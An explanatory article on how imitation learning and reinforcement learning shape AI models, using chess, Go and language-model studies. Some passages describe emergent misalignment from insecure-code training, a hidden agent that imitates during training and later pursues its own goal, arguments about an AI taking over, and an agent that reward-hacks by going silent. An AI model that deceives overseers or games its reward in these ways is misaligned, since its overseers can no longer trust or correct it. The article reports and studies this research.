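The behavior cloning loss helps to explain this. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.01 without an instruction, and 0.99 when instructed to speak Spanish. In a network that turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, training pushes up the correct word's score with strength $1 - p$, where $p$ is the word's current probability. The instruction therefore reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.01, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still learns to use them.

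The same approach reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and removed it for testing. The models misbehaved far less on general questions than models trained without the instruction, but they still wrote insecure code.

Any extra sentence might have helped just by disturbing the training, so the researchers tried others. An instruction saying that the code often contains a subtle error reduced the misbehavior. A very similar instruction that only mentioned writing code did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. In another test, they first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked much like an instruction to speak Spanish, so the effect came from what the sentence meant to the model. A matching test with Alice, a character who used capitals, had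 a weaker effect, which they could not explain.

The treated models still gave rare misaligned answers, and some later instructions about writing code could bring the misbehavior back. Small differences in wording also mattered, with instructions that mentioned malice working better than those that mentioned only evil. Tan and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, though they cite work by Azarbal and colleagues in which a similar method helped in reinforcement learning.

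### Human shortcuts and literal machines

People also sometimes take shortcuts or miss the intended rule. Dubey's players ran straight to the princess, and Lake and Baroni's participants treated "fep" as a color. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday reasoning problems to people and language models and found that changing one word could make both more or less accurate. Such a change should have mattered little if they had been reasoning from a full understanding of the situation. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, the answers of gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model, were as similar to individual participants' answers as those were to one another.

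When models depart from people, the models are sometimes more logical. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with equal numbers of people in each of four languages on sentences of the form "if A, then B". A person who hears "if you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" usually assumes that there is no pay without mowing, although logic does not require it. Some models followed the logic perfectly and did not make such assumptions. The study tested how models interpret sentences, not how they learn from examples. But anyone who teaches by example relies on shared assumptions like these, so a perfectly logical learner can still miss what the teacher meant.

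The puzzle results can also support a more favorable view of the models. Beger and colleagues found that o3, given a few examples per puzzle, usually produced the right grid and, in most of those cases, also stated the intended rule. The CoinRun agent was trained only on CoinRun, so it could not have learned that coins are usually worth collecting, an idea that appears many times in the human writing used to train language models. Pretraining seems to lead models to favor many of the rules that people find plausible, along with some that people do not, such as rules based on the numerical order of color codes.

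### What a fair comparison requires

As with the risotto cook, we can tell which rule a learner has adopted only from cases where the possible rules disagree. For the red balls and blue cubes, those cases are a red cube and a blue ball, so researchers should ask both people and machines to sort them. If people and machines sort them differently, neither has made a mistake unless the examples or instructions showed whether color or shape mattered.

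People and models should also receive the same information in the same form. In the ConceptARC comparison, people saw pictures and the models mostly saw numbers. People given tables of numbers might start sorting color codes too, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. Giving the models pictures does not fully solve the problem, because they read images poorly, which hides rules they have understood.

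Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a model of human reasoning, as *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) also argues. The model should also reproduce people's biases and typical errors. To check this, researchers need to keep people's wrong answers and the reasons for them, which the ConceptARC study of people did not do. They also need to know whether the model was trained on answers containing those mistakes. If it was, as Lake and Baroni's network was, similar mistakes are weak evidence of similar reasoning.

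Prior experience is the hardest thing to match between people and machines. An adult has spent decades handling objects, and a language model has read more than anyone could in a lifetime, so the examples in an experiment add little to what either has already seen. Researchers can't make these histories equal, but they can remove one source of help at a time and see whose performance drops. Dubey and colleagues did this with people by disguising the key and the door, and the test with swapped symbols did it with GPT-5.2. Testing both people and machines with both kinds of change would show which knowledge each relies on when the examples fit more than one rule.

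Tests of a fine-tuned model must also cover subjects outside its training examples. In the insecure code experiments, a test of programming alone would have shown that the models had learned to write insecure code, but not what else they had learned.

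## How a model can outperform the people it copies

Chess players of the same strength do not all make the same mistakes. A model that copies thousands of them can sometimes cancel out those mistakes and play better than any of them, even if it is never rewarded for winning. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect and worked out when it can occur.

### Why a perfect copy cannot beat the best demonstrator

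Suppose $k$ people supply the training data, and person $i$ follows the policy $f_i$. Let $R(f)$ be the average score of a policy $f$ on some test, such as the share of chess positions in which it picks the best move. If $\hat f$ is the policy that a model learns by imitation alone, transcendence means that

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The model has to beat its best demonstrator, not just the average one. If it copied three players who find the best move in 40, 50 and 70 percent of positions, it needs to find the best move in more than 70 percent.

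Zhang and colleagues first prove that faithful copying cannot achieve this (their Proposition 1). They assume unlimited data, a network that can represent any policy, and demonstrators who are all equally likely to have supplied the example for any given situation. The policy with the lowest loss is then the average of the demonstrators:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

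Here $x$ is the situation and $y$ is the action. A model that samples moves from this average in effect picks one of the three players at random for each move. It scores (40 + 50 + 70)/3, or about 53 percent. An average is never higher than the highest value in it, so the model cannot beat the player who scores 70 percent.

### Choosing the most likely move

A model does not have to sample moves in the proportions it learned. Engineers can adjust a setting called temperature, written $\tau$, which changes each probability $p(y)$ to

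$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. Lower temperatures favor the likelier actions, and close to 0 the model almost always takes the likeliest one. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, but it leads to the same choice as the temperature approaches 0.)

Imagine a group of equally good players. In 80 percent of positions, they find the best move 60 percent of the time, and their errors scatter evenly over four other moves. In the remaining 20 percent, they find the best move only 30 percent of the time and otherwise all make the same tempting mistake. Each player, and a model that samples faithfully, finds the best move in 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 percent of positions. Lowering the temperature changes the model's results as follows:

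| Temperature | Best move where errors scatter | Best move where players share an error | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 16% | 75% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

At a low temperature, the model picks the move that most players would choose, as if they had voted. This is the best move when the players' errors are spread over different moves. But when the players share an error, the model makes it every time, even though the players sometimes avoided it. If such positions made up more than about 57 percent of the total, the model would do worse than the players it copied.

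Zhang and colleagues prove that a model outperforms its best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always taking the model's most likely action does too (Proposition 2). This can happen even with a single demonstrator. A player who knows the best move but plays a random one 20 percent of the time still plays the best move most often, so a model trained on that player's moves can avoid the mistakes at a low temperature (Proposition 3).

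A model can also outperform its demonstrators when each is good at something different (Proposition 4). Suppose one player always finds the best move in openings and another in endgames, and each picks at random among ten moves in the other phase. If the test has equal numbers of openings and endgames, each player scores 55 percent. Because the weaker player's guesses in any position are spread over ten moves, the average of the two players gives the best move a probability of 55 percent and each other move only 5 percent. A model that takes the most likely move under this average is therefore always right.

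### A chess model better than its teachers

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters, which they called ChessFormers, on human games from the website Lichess. One network learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300 and a third from players rated up to 1500. A higher rating means a stronger player. The networks received each game as a line of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and learned to predict the next character. They never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The text included the result of the game, but the networks were not rewarded for winning, so their chess skill came entirely from human examples.

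Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

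A rating of 1500 is still well below expert level. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) gives the mean rating on Lichess as 1525, so a network that had copied only weak players played about as well as the average Lichess player.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues took games that the network trained on the weakest players' games had played at the low temperature, and sampled the moves it might have made at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the network's chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 percent on average, but by more than 5 percentage points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 percent. One would expect this if weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and different players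 make different blunders.

However, a low temperature removes the network's own random errors as well as the players'. A network that has never seen a board will sometimes produce a bad or illegal move that no player would have made. Some of the rise from temperature 1 to 0.001 may therefore come from correcting the network's copying errors. This cannot explain how the network outperformed the players it copied, but the full rise may overstate how much the vote improved on them.

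### Why varied mistakes matter

Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed to surpass its demonstrators because their moves were less varied. They describe a 1000-rated player as roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but they don't think random errors alone separate a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. If players at 1500 tend to misunderstand the same things, a vote among them will preserve the misunderstanding.

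They measured variety by the entropy of the players' moves, which is highest when players choose all the legal moves equally often and zero when everyone plays the same one. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of legal moves puts every position on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was highest for players rated up to 1000, lower for those rated up to 1300 and lowest for those rated up to 1500.

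The pattern fits their explanation, but it covers only three datasets. It also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique and the records contain only one move for each. Entropy is also an ambiguous measure, because it falls both when players make the same mistakes and when they agree on the best move. A limit on what a small network can learn without seeing the board would also explain why stronger demonstrators did not produce a stronger player.

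A simulation by Zhang and colleagues supports the role of variety more directly. Five artificial experts each used a randomly altered version of the correct rule to sort data into ten classes. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. The researchers also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading comprehension questions, but did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

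They caution that the chess result shows only that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Combining what different people know

Voting is only one way for a group to outperform its members. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested each on invented facts about fictional people and places. Programs served as the experts, each generating paragraphs from its own partly wrong version of the facts. The language models had been pretrained on human text, which could not have contained the invented facts.

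*Skill denoising* is the vote described above. When 100 experts each knew 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly by always choosing the most likely word. About 20 experts agreed on each correct answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. When the model sampled its words at a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

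*Skill selection* works even when most people share a misconception, provided they rarely write about the subject. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 10 percent in the other's. On a test divided equally between the fields, each scores 50 percent. If they wrote equally often about both, a model sampling from their combined text at a temperature of 1 would also score 50 percent. But if 90 percent of the text on each subject came from the person who knew it, the model would score 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82 percent, beating both of them without any vote.

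This does not contradict Proposition 1, which assumes that all demonstrators are equally likely to supply an example in any situation. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption and prove that, for two experts $a$ and $b$, a model that samples faithfully can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\Big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is the expected score of expert $a$ on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that text about $x$ came from $a$. On average, experts who know more about a question have to write more about it. In the experiments, each expert knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts and tended to write about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

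People who write on the internet can stay silent about subjects they don't understand, though they don't always. Chess players have to move in every position they reach, so game records leave less room for this kind of selection.

*Skill generalization* means answering questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another might know which river runs through that town. A model that learned both facts could name the river that runs through the person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions, each of which a single expert could answer. The model correctly answered 34 percent of the questions that required facts from two experts. Simple shortcuts, such as giving the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20 percent.

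Wording the individual facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37 percent. Having the model write out the intermediate step, here the name of the town, raised it to over 60 percent. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem back into skill selection, since some expert knows the answer to each step. The model knew nearly all of the individual facts, so its difficulty was combining them.

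A language model that can discuss both contract law and cryptography has an advantage over a person who knows only one of them. It could get that advantage from selection alone, without being better than a lawyer at law. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories leave out the discovery of a skill that nobody in the data had.

### Maia and the imitation of mistakes

Some researchers want a model to keep people's mistakes. McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia, a chess program meant to play like people of a given rating, so that it could eventually help teach them. They trained nine networks on human games from Lichess, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. They tested each network on positions from games not used in its training and counted how often it predicted the move the person had played.

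Weakening a strong program does not produce human-like mistakes. When the researchers limited how far ahead Stockfish could search, the stronger versions were usually better at predicting even weak players' moves. Each Maia network, by contrast, best predicted the moves of players near the rating it had trained on. For players rated around 1100, *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports an accuracy of over 50 percent for Maia and about 35 percent for Stockfish.

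More recent versions of Maia use a single network for all skill levels. Maia-2 takes both players' ratings as input, so researchers can change the ratings without changing anything else (*Playing Dumb*, 2026). In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built its successor, Maia-3, on their own design, which is separate from Zhang's similarly named networks. On 884,049 positions from human games, Maia-3 predicted 57.1 percent of moves, Maia-2 52.0 percent, and the original Maia 51.6 percent. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far.

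People vary too much for any program to come close to 100 percent accuracy, so 57 percent is better than it may sound. In the group of imaginary players above, the most common move is the best one in 80 percent of positions, and 60 percent of players choose it. In the other 20 percent, the most common move is the shared mistake, which 70 percent choose. Even the best possible predictor, which would always pick the most common move, would match only 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62 percent of the players' moves.

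That predictor would also play better than the people it predicted, because its best guess about the next move leaves out their occasional slips. Something similar seems to have happened with Maia. According to *Neural Networks for Chess*, the version trained on players rated around 1100 had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487. It did not search ahead, so its strength came from the move probabilities it had learned from people. A program's rating also depends on who chooses to play it, so the difference of almost 400 points is only a rough measure. But it suggests that a program can predict weak players' moves accurately and still play better than they do.

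A program would need to sample from its probabilities, instead of always taking the likeliest move, to reproduce the players' level as well as their typical moves. Copying one player takes further training, since an average over thousands of people removes individual habits. *Matilda* reports that fine-tuning the original Maia on one person's games improved its predictions of that person by 4 to 5 percentage points. This required at least 5,000 of the person's games, while a newer method needs about 20.

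Maia-3 also shows that a network's behavior at one setting can understate what it has learned. Its rating input is a blend of two learned sets of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000. A setting of 1100 is 78 percent the first set and 22 percent the second. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that changing the blend doesn't change any learned parameter. The same network can therefore predict a beginner's blunder at one setting and a strong player's reply at another.

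### Whether predicting people takes more than human ability

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that learning to predict human text can require more ability than the people who wrote it had. He was writing about OpenAI's GPT language models, in response to the view that a model cannot become more capable than the people whose text it learns from.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A person could write "8051, 83, 97" by choosing 83 and 97 and multiplying them. A model that has seen only "8051" has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is harder. If the primes are very large, a computer can still multiply them easily, but factoring their product is practically impossible. He doesn't expect GPT models to factor such numbers, but the example shows that predicting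 a text can be harder than producing it.

Predicting ordinary writing can also be harder than producing it. Researchers learn the results of an experiment by running it, but a model that has read only the methods section of their paper would need to know enough about the subject to work them out. Writers also spend hours revising a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. When a writer makes a mistake, the model has to predict which mistake it will be. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to imitate their errors convincingly without being equally prone to them. Maia-3 is a modest example, since it can predict a weak chess player's blunder without being limited to weak play.

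The argument describes what training rewards, and critics replied that this is weak evidence of what a network will learn. In the comments on the post, one reader saw no reason to think a model of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, could become such a good predictor. Another objected to Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text is a harder task than being a human, because human brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that people are predictors in the same sense as AI systems.

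Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the narrower claim that imitating human text does not by itself prevent a model from learning abilities that humans lack. Most of his critics in the discussion accepted this much. The claim removes one reason to expect models to stop at human level, but it does not show that any model trained only on human text has passed that level.

Another objection, which a commenter attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that errors can compound and spoil a long text, no matter how well a model predicts the next word. If a model wrongly writes that a player has captured the queen, it may then analyze a game that is no longer possible. Others replied that a model can also detect and correct its errors, as people do when they revise.

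### Whether a very good imitator would be dangerous

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the better a system imitates people, the less likely it is to gain total control over humanity and let humanity die out. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would let humanity die out if they had it, so a system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person.

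Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would probably cause human extinction. Most of these depend on the assumption that some process inside the imitator would take over its behavior. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that a process making those decisions might seek control of the world's resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process would only ever have affected the computation it was part of. The simplest account of its own effects would cover only that computation, so it would have no reason to plan actions in the outside world.

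In a January 2023 post on Twitter, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator may need this ability, but they argue that human planning is a bit lazy and does not involve seizing everything that might help. They also distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. For example, a planning routine might write the emails needed to order computer parts, but the parts will not arrive unless something sends the emails.

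An argument that Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues is harder to dismiss. In it, a hidden agent inside the network imitates people during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter answer that the network would also need a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the agent would only approve that part's output, which a fixed "yes" could do equally well. Training would therefore tend to gradually remove the agent or put its parameters to better use. They concede that their answer is not conclusive and depends partly on the network's design.

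The remaining three arguments concern what the imitator would infer from its data:

- David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", so a network might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter reply that the network has to fit all of its data, and no human behavior looks like taking over the world to make sure of success.
- Gwern Branwen wrote a story in 2022 in which a model comes to treat its own output as part of a story about a superintelligent AI. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator would continue the story as a human author would, and human authors cannot write a plan that would really work.
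- Paul Christiano proposed in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere were broadcasting its data, and would then copy any harmful "mistakes" they inserted. Cohen and Hutter consider this far more complicated than the idea that the data come directly from a world like ours.

Cohen and Hutter's opening argument also has a weakness. Nobody has ever had total control over humanity, so there is no data on what a person would do with it. An imitator with that control would be in an unfamiliar situation, where copies are least reliable. Their best answer is that a faithful imitator would be unlikely to gain it, because people don't. Their conclusion covers only extinction, and a perfect imitation of a fraudster would still commit fraud.

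### Whether the two positions conflict

Yudkowsky's post is about the ability that prediction requires, and Cohen and Hutter's paper is about how a good imitator would behave, so both can be right about the same network. For example, Maia-3 has the knowledge to predict much stronger players, but when its rating is set to 1100, it still predicts the moves of an 1100-rated player. The paper does not directly answer the post, which dates from April 2023, but rebuts arguments Yudkowsky made in 2008 and January 2023.

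The list of primes shows that a model can write much like a human and still have superhuman ability. A perfect predictor would complete each line correctly, and the finished list would look exactly like one a person had made. But anyone who typed in a large product would get its factors, which no person could work out. Cohen and Hutter's standard limits what an imitator's output looks like, but it puts a weaker limit on what other people could do with that output.

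Their argument also assumes that the system is imitating people. A model at a low temperature no longer reproduces the human mix of choices. Each move it makes is still a common human one, so lowering the temperature has no obvious way of producing extreme behavior, but a player who never slips would be easy to tell apart from the people in the data. Asking for more skill than the data contain departs further from imitation. Monroe and colleagues put the strongest human players at about 3000, yet Maia-3's scale runs to 5000. At a setting of 4000, the network has nobody to imitate, so the human games do not determine what it should do.

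The main disagreement is about what a planning ability inside a strong predictor would do. Yudkowsky earlier argued that it would probably come to serve something besides prediction, while Cohen and Hutter think it would probably serve only prediction. The experiments with chess and invented facts can't settle this, because their models are small and their tasks narrow.

A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post remarked that the question was already academic in 2024, because developers no longer relied on human text alone. Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitation, and they consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods a serious danger. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all of today's leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. The safety argument for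 pure imitation therefore does not automatically apply to these models.

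## What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

At a low temperature, a model trained by imitation chooses what most of its demonstrators would do, so it keeps the mistakes that most of them share. To correct a shared mistake, it needs information that copying does not provide, such as whether the move won the game or the answer was right. Reinforcement learning provides this information as a reward. Developers usually train a model to imitate people first and then improve it by reinforcement learning. During the second stage, many also penalize the model for departing from the behavior it learned by imitation.

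### The reward and the penalty

Let $\pi_0$ be the imitator, $\pi$ the policy in training, and $R(y)$ the reward for a complete answer $y$. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first term is the policy's average reward. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one gives more probability to answers that the imitator rarely gives. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. The penalty helps a language model keep writing normal sentences as it is trained to increase reward, and limits how far it can exploit a badly chosen reward.

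The objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. This means that $R(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every answer, and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

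The new policy's probability for each answer is the imitator's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the imitator as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. If the imitator gives an answer zero probability, the new policy does too, however high the reward.

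Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The odds of success then rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,026 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the imitator succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, its odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 22,026 gives odds of about 22 to 1, or a 96 percent chance of success.

| Imitator's chance of success | Best policy with β = 0.1 | Best policy with β = 0.05 |
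|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.96% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% | 33% |

The penalty explains the difference between the rows. Raising the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 96 percent moves the policy about 6.4 nats away from the imitator. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty for that move is 0.64, which is less than the reward gained. Reaching the same success rate from 1 in a billion would bring a penalty of almost 2, and the maximum reward for an answer is 1.

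In the chess positions where only 30 percent of players found the best move, a vote could not select it, but a reward for that move and a $\beta$ of 0.1 would lead the best policy to play it over 99.9 percent of the time.

### What the human examples buy

A lower $\beta$ makes rare successes worth pursuing on paper, but the policy still has to find them. Many developers use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model attempts each problem several times and the training compares the attempts with one another. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain what this means for hard problems. An attempt with reward $r_i$ receives the score

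$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. (A tiny constant added to $\sigma_r$ avoids division by zero.) Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

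If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about one in every 125 groups of eight attempts will contain a success, which is slow but workable for reinforcement learning. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, only about one group in 125 million will. A network that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ attempts. Learning from human text can bring a model close enough to good answers that it produces some of them by chance, and reward can then make those answers common.

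Reinforcement learning benefits robots in the same way, but it hardly helped the version of FetchMan trained on too few demonstrations. RL-100, a system for real robot arms, also starts from human demonstrations.

### When staying close is not enough

The penalty keeps a policy close to a model of people, but the policy can still be far from the people themselves. For example, a model of a teacher who never ignores a student might still give ignoring one a probability of 1 in 1,000, because there is too little evidence to rule it out. A policy identical to the model incurs no penalty, yet it sometimes ignores a student. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy and a trusted person can both have a tiny KL divergence from the same model even though the policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

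Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of people's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For an event that is easy to describe but has never happened, one program predicts that people will go on as usual afterward. Another predicts the same behavior until the event, and then whatever earns the most reward. Both fit all the data, and the second program is only a little longer, so the imitator has to give it some weight. Reinforcement learning can then favor the reward-seeking behavior with only a limited increase in KL divergence from the imitator, even if the people in the data would never behave that way. More data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

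Cohen and colleagues also used Mixtral, an open language model, to train an agent that played a teacher in a written conversation. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and another program rewarded the agent for how positive they sounded. The 20-nat agent learned to have the teacher say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too. Each blank reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, and blank replies are so short that many fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its allowed divergence early on to establish the silence, and maintaining it required little more. The 10-nat agent established the silence only part of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral above the 20-nat agent in 89 percent of cases and above the 10-nat agent in 85 percent.

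A divergence of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behavior the model would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent was probably further from real people than from the model of them.

The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. The theorem assumes that a behavior is simple because it earns a high reward. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but the reward was not what made it simple. A condescending teacher is also far less harmful than the catastrophes that worry Cohen and colleagues. They suggest a more cautious imitator that uses several plausible models of the person, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and asks a human for help when the models disagree. If one of those models is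 correct, an action the person would never take gets a probability of zero, and no policy with a finite penalty can take it. Cohen and colleagues do not yet have a practical way to compute such an imitator.

### Games with and without human examples

The effects of imitation and reinforcement learning are easiest to separate in games, because developers have trained strong programs both with and without human examples. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2016 that AlphaGo's first network learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human Go players and predicted 57 percent of their moves in games it had not seen. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and it won more than 80 percent of its games against the original, which had learned only by imitation. The complete program combined networks like these with a search through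 possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

AlphaGo played better when it chose which moves to search using the network trained to imitate people, rather than the stronger network trained further by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

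AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned without human games, starting with random moves and playing only against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. The two programs differed in more than their use of human games, so the score alone does not show that human examples had limited the earlier one. A better comparison used the same network design for learning from human games and for learning from self-play. The self-play network was worse at predicting human moves but better at Go.

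AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because the rules of Go provide a useful reward from the start when a program plays itself. A beginner who plays only champions will lose every game and learn little from the results, but one who plays a copy of itself wins about half the time, however badly both play, and the opponent improves at the same rate. Mathematics problems do not become easier to suit a weak solver, so it can fail too often to learn much from the results.

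StarCraft II is harder to learn this way because a player has far more possible actions and cannot see most of the map. Vinyals and colleagues reported in 2019 that AlphaStar's imitation stage used nearly a million recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth of the rankings. The resulting agent ranked above 84 percent of human players, about the level of its demonstrators. After reinforcement learning against a league of other agents, the final version ranked above 99.8 percent. The developers penalized the agent throughout this stage for departing from the imitator, so human games influenced all of its training.

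Minecraft players must gather materials and make a series of tools before they can mine a diamond. In 2022, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network called VPT on about 70,000 hours of online video. A separate network, trained on about 2,000 hours of recorded play, inferred the players' key presses and mouse movements from the video. Imitation alone taught VPT to chop down trees and make a crafting table, which takes a proficient player less than a minute. After further imitation and reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute games. A network that began reinforcement learning with random behavior earned almost no reward.

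A year later, Hafner and colleagues showed that a program can mine diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Their program, DreamerV3, learned to predict the consequences of its actions and used those predictions to practice. However, its task was easier than VPT's, because it ended at the diamond and let the program craft a tool with a single command instead of using the mouse. Its designers also told it which intermediate steps mattered by rewarding it for them.

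### Collecting coins in an open field

A smaller experiment allows a direct comparison with the people who were copied. Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from humans*, asked five volunteers to collect coins in a virtual field 160 meters on each side. The field contained 325 coins, most of them in four clusters, and each coin was visible only within eight meters. The researchers used ten eight-minute runs from each volunteer. The volunteers collected 244 coins on average.

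The researchers trained 50 policies by behavior cloning, one for each run. None matched the people. The policies received their position and the direction of the nearest visible coin as input but had no record of where they had been, which may explain part of the shortfall. The researchers then gave each policy 10 million steps of reinforcement learning, with one point for every coin. Afterward, 39 of the 50 policies beat the average human score and 31 beat the run they had copied. Policies trained by reinforcement learning alone scored far lower after the same number of steps.

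| Share of coins collected | Human runs | Policies with imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70% | 80% | 88% |
| More than 80% | 22% | 38% |
| More than 85% | 10% | 0% |

The combined method therefore beat the average person in the study but not the best runs. It also used far more practice. Its ten million steps correspond to nearly 2,900 runs in the field, while each volunteer completed 20.

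Giammarino and colleagues attribute the advantage over pure reinforcement learning mainly to how the policies explored. Those that had copied people already searched the field in a human-like way, so they found more coins to learn from. But when the researchers removed the information about nearby coins and left only the position, reinforcement learning could no longer improve on the imitators, because reward can't make up for missing information that a policy needs.

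### Copying answers and earning rewards

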